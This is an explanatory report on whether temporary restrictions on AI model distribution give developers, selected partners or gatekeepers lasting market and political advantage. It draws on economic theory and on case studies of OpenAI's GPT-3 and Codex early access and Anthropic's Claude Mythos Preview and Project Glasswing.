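# Whether temporary limits on AI distribution create lasting market and political advantage

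## How an advantage can outlast a temporary limit

A temporary distribution limit is a rule or company decision that restricts who may use an AI model for a period meant to end. That period is the window, and its end, the sunset, comes on a set date or once a stated condition is met. During the window, a gatekeeper, which can be the developer, a government or both, chooses the organisations that get access, known as selected partners. General release follows, when any customer can use the model, with or without safeguards. Anthropic, the US company behind the Claude models, ran a window of about two months in 2026 for Claude Mythos Preview.

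The case for such a limit is that attackers may benefit from a new model before defenders have adapted to it. This argument comes up mainly in cybersecurity and biology. In cybersecurity, *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) attributes the problem to the number of steps each side must take. An attacker finds a flaw, turns it into a working exploit and strikes. A defender has to find the same flaw, write, test and ship a patch, and then wait for users to install it. Biology has a similar imbalance that lasts longer, since a vaccine takes many months at best to develop, test and distribute. When Anthropic released a public version of Mythos in June 2026, it restricted biology and chemistry as well as cybersecurity, according to *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), an essay from the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank.

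Landolt and colleagues turn the cybersecurity argument into a game. An AI laboratory first chooses when each side gets its model, and then an attacker and a defender race over a set of software flaws. Giving both sides the model on the same day does not help the defender and can even hurt, because the attacker's path is still shorter. Withholding the model from both sides doesn't create a gap either, but giving the defender alone early access does. The laboratory sets the length of that window by weighing the defender's gain against what the laboratory loses by waiting. The game assumes that attackers stay a generation behind for the whole window. Commey (2026) drops that assumption in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*. There, partners get an exclusive head start only if they put their defences in place before attackers find a substitute model good enough for the same task.

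On this account, unequal access provides the protection, so the protection always gives someone a commercial or political lead. How much of that lead remains after the limits expire can vary.

### Who can come out ahead

The developer is the obvious candidate for a lasting advantage, because it can keep its strongest model for itself and a few customers while selling weaker ones to everybody else. *The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson, 2026) studies a company that sells access to AI and also competes with its own customers. Such a company can give rivals slow or unreliable service on a shared model, but competition reduces that advantage over time. Besanson argues that the profits from denying rivals the top model last longer, because competition among ordinary models does not reduce them. The analysis assumes a single supplier, so it does not cover a rival laboratory releasing an equally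 good model. These profits also come from withholding the model, so the analysis does not establish whether any would continue after the limit ends.

An AI developer has a conflict of interest when it competes with its own customers. Cursor, a coding startup, buys Anthropic's models and competes with Anthropic's own coding tool, Claude Code, which overtook Cursor in revenue, according to The Decoder's *The AI industry's platform trap*. But a developer that temporarily limits distribution gives up sales, and a competitor may use the time to sign customers the developer turned away. The developer can easily end up worse off than it would have been without the limit.

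Selected partners gain time to repair their own systems before anyone else, build products on the new model, and learn what it does badly. Their access can also last longer than other users'. In June 2026 a US export order shut down other versions of Mythos, but some early testers, including the network equipment maker Cisco and the industrial security firm Dragos, kept access to the preview. The European Union's cybersecurity agency lost its access, Constantin (2026) reported in *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order*.

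A gatekeeper benefits from being able to decide who gets access, even if it never sells a product. The Stimson Center essay argues that access limits concentrate power in a few companies and US agencies, and that a government can use them to discipline firms it dislikes. The essay grants that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos but objects to the precedent. It also warns that countries that see Washington cut off foreign users may decide to build on Chinese models instead, which would reduce the influence the limit created.

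### The right comparison

Residual advantage is what the favoured parties still hold after the sunset, beyond what they would have held with no limit. The comparison matters because large firms would have bought first even without a limit, since they have the budgets, engineers and contracts. They may also already have the customers, which the National Law Review's *Critical AI Competition Question* considers the decisive asset. Microsoft, for example, can put AI into the office software that businesses use every day, while a rival with a better product still has to persuade them to open something new.

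A security company might have 20% of its market before a window and 30% a year after the sunset. If it would have reached 27% by buying the model on the day of an ordinary release, its residual advantage is three points, and the other seven points of growth are due to its size. (These numbers are invented, like the others in the worked examples below.) The residual advantage can also be negative, most plausibly for a developer that delayed its own sales.

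Measuring the advantage from a temporary limit requires estimating how the market would have developed without it. Comparing partners with firms that lacked access during the window confuses the effect of access with the reasons for selection. Gatekeepers pick organisations that run important software, and those organisations were likely to do well anyway. Firms that nearly qualified are a better comparison, as are the partners' own growth rates before the window opened. People who claim that a window "created" a market leader usually don't make these comparisons.

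### Why a small lead can grow

Most commercial leads disappear as rivals copy them, but some grow. The standard explanation comes from Arthur (1989), *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, which studies technologies with increasing returns, meaning that each becomes more useful as more people adopt it. Chance early events can lead an economy to settle on one of these technologies even if it isn't the best, and ordinary taxes or subsidies may not undo the result.

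*On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) first set out the argument, using a model in which two technologies, A and B, compete for buyers who arrive one at a time in random order. Half of the buyers naturally prefer A and half prefer B, but each buyer also values a technology more when more people have already chosen it. For a buyer who prefers B, technology A is worth a + s·n_A and technology B is worth b + s·n_B, where n_A and n_B count earlier adopters, s is the value each adopter adds, and b is larger than a. This buyer chooses A once A's lead, n_A − n_B, exceeds (b − a)/s. From then on, buyers of both types choose A, so its lead can only widen. Arthur calls this lock-in.

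Suppose technologies A and B compete for buyers who are equally likely to favour either. Each buyer values their favourite 9.5 points above the alternative, and each earlier adopter of a technology adds one point to its value. Once either technology is ten adopters ahead, every later buyer chooses it. If they start level, each has an even chance of reaching that lead. If A starts five adopters ahead, its chance rises to 75%, and if it starts ten ahead, it has already won. In Arthur's work, early leads arise by accident, whereas a temporary limit on distribution gives one side a lead deliberately.

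Arthur's historical example is the car engine. Around 1896 to 1898, one or two petrol designs were briefly better than the steam engines of the day. Manufacturers moved to petrol and steam never caught up, although later engineering studies suggest it might have been at least as good with equal development. Arthur rightly advises caution about such claims, since no one can test how steam cars would have developed.

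Several of Arthur's assumptions fit AI badly. His buyers choose once and keep what they chose, while a company that uses an AI model can switch suppliers or use several at once. His technologies have no owner to set prices, whereas an AI laboratory that has fallen behind can cut its prices to win customers back. And if the gains from extra adopters level off, the lock-in result weakens and both technologies can share the market. So the theory shows that a temporary lead can become permanent, but whether it does depends on what the lead consists of.

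### Data, customers, talent and rules

The data a developer collects while access is limited may give it a lasting advantage. It may be able to see how demanding users work with the model and where the model falls short, and can use what it learns to improve the next version. Commey lists the exposure of prompts and outputs to the provider as a possible drawback of controlled access.

Hagiu and Wright (2020), in *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage*, work out when learning from customer data keeps a firm ahead. An incumbent and an entrant compete on price in each period. Each product has a standalone value, s_I for the incumbent and s_E for the entrant, plus a learned value that rises with the firm's number of past customers, N_I or N_E, until it reaches a ceiling. Either firm may sell below cost today, because customers won now make the product better later.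 The entrant wins if and only if s_E − s_I ≥ Δ(N_I, N_E), where Δ is the incumbent's advantage from learning, which rises with N_I and falls with N_E. If the standalone values and learning curves are identical, the firm with more past customers wins this period, learns more, and wins every later period.

A window adds to N_I before the contest starts, so it can decide who wins. Hagiu and Wright also prove that, in their basic setting, the firm that creates more total value from any given starting point wins. This result is reassuring about markets in general, but much less so when there has been a window, because the gatekeeper has chosen the starting point.

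An entrant that starts with less data can still win if its learning curve ends higher and both firms are patient, because it has more to gain from each new customer and will accept bigger losses to get them. A laboratory with a better training method can be in that position. Hagiu and Wright also distinguish learning across users, where one customer's data improves the product for everyone, from learning within a user, where it improves the product only for that customer. Learning within a user makes existing customers reluctant to leave but doesn't attract new ones.

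In *Is knowledge power?*, a plainer account for business readers, Hagiu and Wright conclude that data gives a strong position only if the value it adds is high, lasting, proprietary, hard to replace with other data, and hard to copy. TikTok's recommendations meet these conditions, but smart thermostats don't, because they learn a household's habits quickly and a newcomer can match them. Data from an AI window probably meets the conditions in some cases but not others. Everyone can read a security patch once a partner publishes it. But a record of how experts steered a model through a long, difficult investigation stays in the developer's logs, and rivals have no easy substitute until they have expert users of their own.

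Forcing the developer to share such records might not solve the problem. In Hagiu and Wright's 2020 analysis, an entrant that expects to receive the incumbent's data has less reason to compete for customers now, and in some cases consumers end up worse off.

Customers are a second source of lasting advantage, because they can stay with a supplier even when the data is worthless. A buyer faces a switching cost when changing suppliers means repeating an investment in equipment, training or a working relationship. Farrell and Klemperer (2006), in *Coordination and Lock-In*, survey how switching costs affect competition. In their simplest example, two identical firms compete to sell a customer one unit in each of two periods. Supplying a unit costs 10, and switching costs the customer 3. In the second period the chosen firm can charge 13, because the other firm's price of 10 plus the switching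 cost also comes to 13. Both firms anticipate this, so competition for the customer drives the first-period price down to 7. The customer pays 20 in total, which is what the two units cost to supply.

Lock-in is harmless in that example because the firms competed before it set in. A temporary limit on distribution can remove that competition. If only one company has a model of the new kind, and it admits partners by invitation, no rival forces the opening price down to 7, so the supplier can charge 10 or more at first and 13 later. How much this matters depends on whether partners had other models good enough for the job when they signed.

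Evidence from outside AI suggests that institutions tend to stay with their suppliers. Farrell and Klemperer cite a 1993 study by Greenstein, which found that US federal agencies buying mainframe computers in the 1970s were likely to choose their existing vendor again, even after Greenstein controlled for other reasons the two might have been a good match. Still, Farrell and Klemperer describe lock-in as "seldom absolute". A firm that must charge old and new customers the same price is tempted to keep it high and profit from the old ones. This leaves new customers to smaller rivals, so large market shares tend to shrink. AI customers can also use software that connects an application to several suppliers and lets them move work from one to another. Besanson expects this software to weaken lock-in where it is well developed. A customer lead therefore lasts while switching costs more than customers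 would gain from a better or cheaper substitute, and while existing customers still make up most of the market.

It is harder to tell whether an advantage in talent would last. People who work with the strongest model learn to use it before others do, and ambitious engineers may move to the places that have it. This advantage lasts only if the skill is hard to learn elsewhere and the people stay. If the skill amounts to knowing which instructions work, other firms' staff will have it soon after general release, and employees who leave take their knowledge to competitors. Good engineers were already gathering at the largest laboratories without a limit, so a temporary limit improves their recruitment only if it attracts people who would otherwise have gone elsewhere.

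A temporary limit can also give a few companies influence over the permanent rules, because it puts them in regular contact with the officials who are deciding those rules and need people who know the model. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for an antitrust waiver so that competing laboratories could discuss joint limits on the pace of development. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind backed variations of the proposal within hours. Companies also approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption. The Trump administration dismissed that bid as "moat-digging", an attempt to keep rivals out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

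That episode is weak evidence about the effect of windows, because officials would have heard from these companies anyway, and in this case the administration's answer was hostile. A window could also give companies a role in writing the tests a model must pass, the list of approved users, and the paperwork a newcomer has to file. That influence lasts if it shapes a rule with no expiration date. It fades when the rule expires along with the window, or when officials also consult the firms that the gatekeeper left out.

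### How quickly a lead fades

Each channel has something that feeds the lead and something that wears it away, and a simple formula puts the two together:

A(t) = A0·e^((g−d)t)

A0 is the residual advantage on the day the limit ends, and A(t) is what remains of it t months later. Each month the advantage reinforces itself by a fraction g of its current size, for instance as new data attracts new customers, and loses a fraction d as rivals catch up and contracts run out. These changes compound from month to month.

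Suppose a firm has a lead of 10 points of market share when the window ends, and d − g is 0.1 a month. The lead halves about every 7 months (ln 2 / 0.1 ≈ 6.9) and is under 1 point after two years. If g exceeds d, even slightly, the lead grows. The table compares the case where d − g is 0.1 with two others. All the rates are illustrative, not measured from a real market.

| Months after the sunset | Erosion wins (d − g = 0.1) | Rates equal (g = d) | Feedback wins (g − d = 0.02) |
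|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 points | 10.0 points | 10.0 points |
| 7 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 11.5 |
| 12 | 3.0 | 10.0 | 12.7 |
| 24 | 0.9 | 10.0 | 16.2 |

Substitutes raise d more than anything else does. The researcher Nathan Lambert, cited in the Stimson Center essay, estimates that open models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, trail the best closed ones by only six to nine months. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) credits open weights with lowering barriers to entry and countering the concentration of AI in a few rich firms. If an open model of similar ability arrives within nine months, a lead that rests on having the better model should not last much longer than that, though a customer who would have to retrain a whole department to switch may stay anyway.

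The formula makes three important simplifications. Its rates never change, while in Hagiu and Wright's analysis learning stops at a ceiling, so g should fall as data accumulates. It puts no cap on market share. It also has no tipping point, whereas in Arthur's theory a lead can no longer disappear once it reaches ten adopters. The formula is most useful for considering which rate is larger, and for how long.

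Giving one firm a single pair of rates is also misleading, because the channels fade at different speeds. If 8 points of a 10-point lead rest on a better model and shrink at a rate of 0.3 a month, and the other 2 rest on a favourable rule and shrink at 0.02 a month, the total six months after the sunset is about 3.1 points. An analyst who looked only at that figure and assumed a constant rate of decline would forecast less than 0.1 points two years after the sunset. About 1.2 points would actually remain, nearly all of it from the rule.

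## GPT-3 and Codex: early access from 2020 to 2022

Most limits on AI models are too recent for us to know what became of the early leads. The best historical case is OpenAI's handling of GPT-3, a language model that wrote and summarised text, and Codex, a version of GPT-3 that wrote computer code. Developers had to apply for access to GPT-3 from June 2020 until November 2021, so five years of results now exist. The companies that had these models first are still competing, though both models are long obsolete.

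OpenAI, the US laboratory that later launched ChatGPT, had already held back a model in 2019. It feared that people would use GPT-2 to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text at scale (*Better language models and their implications*, 2019). In what it called a staged release, OpenAI published only a small version, with 124 million parameters, in February, then larger ones in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November.

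Nobody paid for GPT-2, so there were no customers to lock in. Four research institutions studied the full model early under a non-commercial agreement, according to OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*. Everyone else downloaded the smaller versions and ran them on their own machines, so OpenAI had no record of how they used them. OpenAI's technical lead was also short. By August it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and other developers had released larger models before OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* made the full model public. OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse by then, which is consistent with both opinions that researchers gave MIT Technology Review at the time, that the delay was a smart precaution and that it was a publicity stunt. OpenAI did gain some influence over others, as Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and the Allen Institute for AI adopted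 similar staged releases.

### From private beta to open sign-up

GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, and OpenAI never published them. On 11 June 2020 it opened a private beta of an API, which let developers' software send text to a model on OpenAI's computers and get text back. OpenAI (2020) explained that sales would fund its research, that few organisations could run a model that large themselves, and that it could cut off anyone who misused a hosted model. OpenAI had to approve each customer, and it reviewed each customer's software before launch, asking who would use it and how freely those users could generate text.

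The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020) described a planned free beta of two months, but the beta lasted seventeen.

On 22 September 2020 Microsoft (2020) announced that it would "exclusively license" GPT-3. OpenAI's own announcement the same day left out the word "exclusive" and told developers they would keep their access through the API. A Microsoft spokesperson told Gizmodo that the licence gave the company unique access to the code behind the model. Other companies could pay to use GPT-3 through the API, while Microsoft could also build the model directly into its own products. The API also ran on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service.

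By March 2021 more than 300 applications were using GPT-3, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI makes GPT-3 generally available through its API*. OpenAI ended the waiting list on 18 November 2021. OpenAI (2021) credited this to better safeguards, including a free content filter and models that followed instructions more reliably. Developers still had to be in a supported country and obey the usage rules.

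Codex followed a similar path, but Microsoft had a head start. GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting site, opened a limited preview of Copilot, a coding assistant built on Codex, in June 2021. OpenAI began letting selected outside developers build on Codex about six weeks later, and GitHub made Copilot generally available in June 2022. In its 2026 index of workplace AI, Okta, which sells login-management software, attributes Copilot's early lead to being first.

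### What OpenAI learned from early users

In 2022 OpenAI published the method behind its instruction-following models, known as InstructGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes three stages. First, about 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. The contractors then ranked several answers to the same prompt, and a second model learned to predict their rankings. Finally, GPT-3 answered new prompts and was trained to get higher scores from the second model.

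Customers supplied many of those prompts, and their share rose from stage to stage.

| Training stage | Prompts written by contractors | Prompts from customers | Customers' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating good answers | 11,295 | 1,430 | 11% |
| Predicting rankings | 6,623 | 26,584 | 80% |
| Practising for a high score | 0 | 31,144 | 100% |

The prompts came from the Playground, a web page for trying out the models, where OpenAI repeatedly notified users that it might train on what they typed. The researchers excluded data from customers' finished products, removed personal information, and took at most 200 prompts from any one user. Customers contributed about six prompts each to the last stage, which implies roughly 5,200 customers.

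Human raters preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of a GPT-3 model of the same size 85% of the time. They even preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the full GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues also trained GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two public collections of language tasks that any rival could have used. Against a common baseline, InstructGPT won 73% of comparisons, the FLAN version 30% and the T0 version 27%. The comparison favours OpenAI because the test prompts came from other customers of the same API, but a company selling to those customers would want to do well on that test.

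OpenAI got this data because it hosted the model. If it had published GPT-3's parameters, users would have run the model elsewhere, as they did with GPT-2. The waiting list probably reduced the amount of data, since fewer people could use the Playground. But it helped in one small way, because applicants had to describe what they wanted to build, and contractors turned some of those descriptions into training prompts.

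Rivals soon found other sources of training data. Any company could hire people to write prompts and answers. OpenAI had started that way because customers rarely gave the original GPT-3 plain instructions. In 2023 the software company Databricks asked its employees to write about 15,000 examples and published them. A Stanford team used an OpenAI model to generate 52,000 examples for less than $500, then trained a small model called Alpaca on them. This approach, in which a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one's outputs, is called distillation, and it let followers benefit indirectly from the prompts OpenAI had collected. Most of those prompts were also ordinary requests to draft, brainstorm, rewrite or answer questions, so they don't meet Hagiu and Wright's condition that valuable data must be hard to replace.

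### What became of the customer lead

Most of today's business customers arrived after the early-access period. Adoption jumped once ChatGPT launched in late 2022, according to FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), published by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, and by September 2026 more than half of businesses paid for AI. OpenAI was well placed for that growth. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues tracked benchmark scores in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (2025) and found that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 each remained the top-scoring model for roughly a year. Around April 2024, Anthropic and Google began to take the lead for short periods.

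OpenAI's share of the business market fell as its rivals caught up. *Anthropic Now Owns 40% Of Enterprise LLM Spend*, a blog post by the small firm RAXXO Studios, puts OpenAI's share at 50% in 2023, but it repeats industry figures, so the number is only a rough guide. Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers* cites a Menlo Ventures estimate that by the end of 2025 Anthropic had 40% of the market, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. Menlo has invested in Anthropic and benefits when Anthropic looks strong.

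Ramp, which sells corporate cards, tracks the share of its business customers that pay each AI company. Anthropic's share rose from under 1% in mid-2023 to 34.4% in April 2026, when it passed OpenAI for the first time, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic finally beat OpenAI in business AI adoption*. Ramp has an interest here, since many of its investors have also backed Anthropic, as Freedom Bunker's *1% Of Companies Account For 80% Of OpenAI And Anthropic Spending* (2026) reports. Its customers are mostly American, and The Decoder's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in B2B adoption for the first time* notes that the index ignores how much each one spends. The September figures below come from *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 3* by Ramp's lead economist, Ara Kharazian (2026).

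| Date | What the figure measures | OpenAI | Anthropic | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Share of enterprise spending | 50% | not given | RAXXO Studios |
| End of 2025 | Share of enterprise market | 27% | 40% | Menlo Ventures, in Brookings |
| April 2026 | Share of Ramp's businesses that pay | 32.3% | 34.4% | The Decoder |
| September 2026 | Share of Ramp's businesses that pay | 40.6% | 43.8% | Kharazian |

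Menlo's and Ramp's figures measure different things and are not directly comparable, but both put Anthropic ahead of OpenAI among businesses. OpenAI has done better with individuals. The consultancy Fideres finds in *The AI boom is following a familiar script* that OpenAI still has a high share of consumer use.

Copilot's early access to Codex did not keep competitors out of the coding market either. Cursor's maker, founded after GitHub opened its preview, raised money in November 2025 at a valuation of $29.3 billion. Codex also fell behind. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to hundreds of models through one interface, programmers moved from one version of Anthropic's Claude to the next during 2025 and then to a model from xAI. GitHub started buying from Anthropic too. Copilot and Cursor together accounted for about $1.2 billion of Anthropic's $5 billion annual revenue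 rate in 2025, according to Freedom Bunker, which cites VentureBeat. GitHub could keep selling Copilot after Codex fell behind because programmers were buying the assistant, and few cared which lab's model it used.

### How readily customers switch

Fradkin's *Demand for LLMs* (2025) provided the first detailed evidence on switching between models, using OpenRouter data. New models gained users quickly, then levelled off within weeks. Some took users from existing models, while others mainly brought in new demand. Fradkin also found developers using several models at once.

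Demirer and colleagues extended that work with more OpenRouter data and with records from Azure. On OpenRouter, the leading model usually held first place for only a few months. None of the ten most popular models in December 2025 had existed in February. Anthropic, Google and xAI each led the market at some point that year.

OpenRouter data probably overstates how readily customers switch. The service's users are disproportionately young technology companies, and it exists to make switching easy. A New York University student thesis, *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (Lisk, 2026), uses the site partly because its technical barriers to switching are low.

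Azure's customers are more established firms, and they switched between models less. The share using more than one model in a month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to about 50% in mid-2025. Most of the firms using several models still sent over 90% of their work to one of them, which Demirer and colleagues interpret as experimentation. These figures overstate competition between suppliers because OpenAI made nearly all the widely used models on Azure during those years, and a firm that tried GPT-4 and then GPT-4o counted as using two models. The researchers also have ties to the companies involved, as two work at Microsoft and one at Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic.

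Ramp's data gives a better view of firms that buy from rival laboratories. Kharazian reports in *Anthropic's breakout month* that 16% of Ramp's businesses paid both OpenAI and Anthropic in early 2026, up from 8% a year before. In September 2026, 43.8% paid Anthropic, 40.6% paid OpenAI and 55.9% paid for any AI, so at least 28.5% paid both (43.8 + 40.6 − 55.9). That is more than half of the businesses that paid for AI. Companies also tell Kharazian that customers have more bargaining power than the laboratories in contract talks.

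OpenAI's existing customers were fairly loyal, but the market grew so fast that their loyalty could not preserve its lead. In the year to April 2026, OpenAI's share of Ramp's businesses barely changed, while Anthropic's quadrupled. Similarly, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, developers on OpenRouter switched to it from the previous Claude almost one for one, and use of OpenAI's GPT-4o hardly changed. Farrell and Klemperer's account of switching costs would predict roughly this result in a growing market. The result could differ in a market that had stopped growing, and Kharazian thinks growth in the number of paying businesses is nearly over.

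### What the waiting list explains

With open sign-up, OpenAI would still have been first with GPT-3, hosted the model and collected prompts, and it would have reached more customers sooner. By the definition of residual advantage used here, the waiting list probably gave OpenAI nothing lasting, and it may have lost the company some early business. OpenAI's strongest surviving position is among consumers, and it began with ChatGPT, which anyone could sign up for from the first day.

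OpenAI also lost staff during this period. Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, who helped write OpenAI's 2019 announcement of GPT-2, left and co-founded Anthropic in 2021, while GPT-3 still had a waiting list. Anthropic, which later passed OpenAI among businesses, therefore began with people who had inside knowledge of OpenAI's restricted models.

It is harder to tell whether the developers OpenAI admitted early gained anything permanent. The education company Quizlet and the search company Algolia were in the first group, but both were established before GPT-3. A proper test would compare developers admitted in 2020 with similar applicants who waited until late 2021, but only OpenAI has the records to do this.

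Microsoft kept the most advantage from this period. As late as December 2025, Demirer and colleagues described its access to OpenAI's models as unique, and most of those models were available only from OpenAI and Azure. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Microsoft put its stake at roughly 27%. That position began with a $1 billion investment in 2019, before GPT-3 had a waiting list. ETCentric's *Microsoft Inks Deal with OpenAI for Exclusive GPT-3 License* (2020) dates the investment to about a year before Microsoft's licence. The licence was valuable because OpenAI kept the model's parameters private, and it continued to do so after the waiting list ended. Neither company's announcement gave the licence an end date.

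## Claude Mythos Preview: two months of selected access in 2026

Developers had to apply individually to join OpenAI's waiting list for GPT-3. In April 2026 Anthropic went further and chose the users itself, giving about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model nobody else could buy. Anthropic had not trained Mythos for hacking, but the model's skill at reading code and working unattended let it find flaws in software and write exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to break into a system. Through the programme, called Project Glasswing, Anthropic wanted the chosen organisations to repair their own products and widely used open-source software before attackers had a comparable tool.

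### Nine weeks from announcement to general release

The public learned of the model in late March, when descriptions of it turned up in data that Anthropic had left open through an error in its content management system, according to Hindustan Times' *Project Glasswing aims to secure the world’s software, and Anthropic’s mythology*. Many partners were already testing it. On 7 April Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) named eleven of them: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software got access, but Anthropic did not name them.

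Anthropic offered these users up to $100 million in credits, which cost it less than their face value because it sets the model's price. Afterwards they would pay $25 for each million tokens (short pieces of text) they sent and $125 for each million they received. Anthropic also gave $4 million to open-source security, with $2.5 million going through the Linux Foundation and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation.

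The limit had no end date. Anthropic said it did not plan to release Mythos Preview to everyone, and that similar models would follow once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs. The end of the limit therefore depended on Anthropic's own judgment of whether its safeguards were good enough.

At least one group gained unauthorized access to the model through an Anthropic vendor, according to Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy*. The limits on sharing findings were loosened sooner than the limits on access. Partners had asked for confidentiality terms at the start, and in May Anthropic relaxed them so that partners could tell other companies, governments and the press what they had found, according to ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws*.

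On 2 June Anthropic announced that it would give access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Each had to meet security requirements first, so even the quickest had the model for only a week before Anthropic put Claude Fable 5 on sale to the public on 9 June. Fable 5 is built on Mythos, but it passes risky questions about cybersecurity and biology to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Partners could upgrade to Mythos 5, which stayed restricted, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*. On 12 June a US export order interrupted sales of both Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

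The partners' exclusive access lasted nine weeks for most uses, but it never fully ended for security work, because they kept a stronger tool than the public could buy. In October Anthropic moved the partners into a standing trusted access programme.

### Who was in and who was out

All eleven named partners had their headquarters in the United States. JPMorganChase was the only bank. The Linux Foundation was the only non-profit and the only partner that could represent open-source maintainers, many of whom are volunteers, though individual maintainers could apply separately. Anthropic's terms already barred companies controlled from China or Russia. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) reports that independent researchers, who look for flaws in other companies' software for bounties, also got no access.

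Starting with the biggest firms makes sense because a flaw in Windows or the iPhone endangers far more people than one in a small company's product. Anthropic used the same reasoning in June, when it estimated that for most of the new partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. But choosing partners this way also favours the companies that already have the most customers.

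*Mythos Sets the World on Edge*, a post on the security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, accepts the logic of starting with big vendors but objects to what that leaves out. Models like Mythos work best on the kind of code they trained on, such as browsers and the Linux kernel. They are weaker on medical devices, industrial control systems and the software of regional banks. An attacker who knows one of those fields could supply the missing expertise, so defenders need specialists there too, and 50 companies don't have enough of them. The post also objects that one private company was deciding whose infrastructure got defended first.

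Just Security lists schools, hospitals and utilities first among those excluded, which already can't afford the best defences. European governments were also excluded, and some asked why a private American company was making decisions that affected their national security. Anthropic didn't control access alone, as the Trump administration reportedly opposed an earlier plan to add 70 organisations.

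Axios reports that organisations lobbied Anthropic for access for two months. The June expansion gave access to some of them, adding organisations in power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware, and it extended well beyond the United States. BT was the first British company to say publicly that it had joined, according to Hale's *BT becomes first UK firm to join Anthropic Project Glasswing* (2026). A small number of Indian organisations also gained access, though Free Press Journal could not name them in *Few Indian Entities Get Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026).

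### What they found, and how much of it they fixed

By 22 May the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, the top two of four grades, according to that day's update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare, which runs network services for websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them in those top two grades. Several partners told Anthropic that they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Anthropic did not publish how many of the partners' candidate flaws turned out to be false, or how many of the 10,000 the partners had repaired. It argued that publishing details before patches were in place would endanger users. That is reasonable, but it means readers cannot tell what share of the candidates were real or what share of the flaws had been fixed.

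The figures for open-source software are much more complete. Anthropic itself used Mythos to scan more than 1,000 projects. The model flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them as serious. Reviewers, nearly all from six outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of those rated serious. They confirmed that 1,587 (90.6%) were real and 1,094 (62.4%) were serious. By then, Anthropic had reported 530 serious bugs to maintainers, who had patched 75.

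Anthropic gave three explanations for the low number of patches. Most of the reports were recent, and maintainers normally have 90 days before details become public. Some maintainers fix bugs without announcing it. Many were also overwhelmed, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) is sceptical, calling the data "fishy" and criticising Anthropic for withholding the details.

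The open-source work continued after general release, so its later results can be examined. The table takes its May figures from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), which reproduces them from Anthropic's public tracker. The May update and the tracker's November figures come from Anthropic (2026).

| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
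| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Checked by reviewers | 1,752 (serious only) | 6,376 |
| Confirmed real, of those checked | 90.6% | 94.2% |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects with a reported flaw | 281 | 680 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

The November column includes flaws that other Claude models found. Even so, maintainers had made only 97 of the 629 repairs by 22 May. Most of the benefit to open-source users came after the selected-access period, when the public could already buy Fable 5.

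The confirmation rate somewhat overstates the model's accuracy because it counts duplicates and bugs that maintainers don't intend to fix, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026). Of the 5,087 reports, 3,225 went straight to maintainers without an outside check. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, looked at flaws that both Claude and a maintainer had graded. Claude rated 91.5% of them as serious, while maintainers rated 51.3% as serious. Garrity also found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them, and totals that didn't match across Anthropic's lists. Garrity's employer, VulnCheck, sells data on software flaws and so has an interest in the subject, but the severity gap comes from Anthropic's published records. The discoveries were real and useful, but much less alarming than the first counts suggested.

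### Gains that spread and gains that partners keep

A patch to shared software reaches everyone who installs it, including the partners' competitors. Mythos found a flaw in wolfSSL, a security library in billions of devices, that would have let an attacker convincingly fake a bank's website. The maintainers have fixed it. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox. When partners patched their own commercial products, their customers benefited, including many organisations that Anthropic left out.

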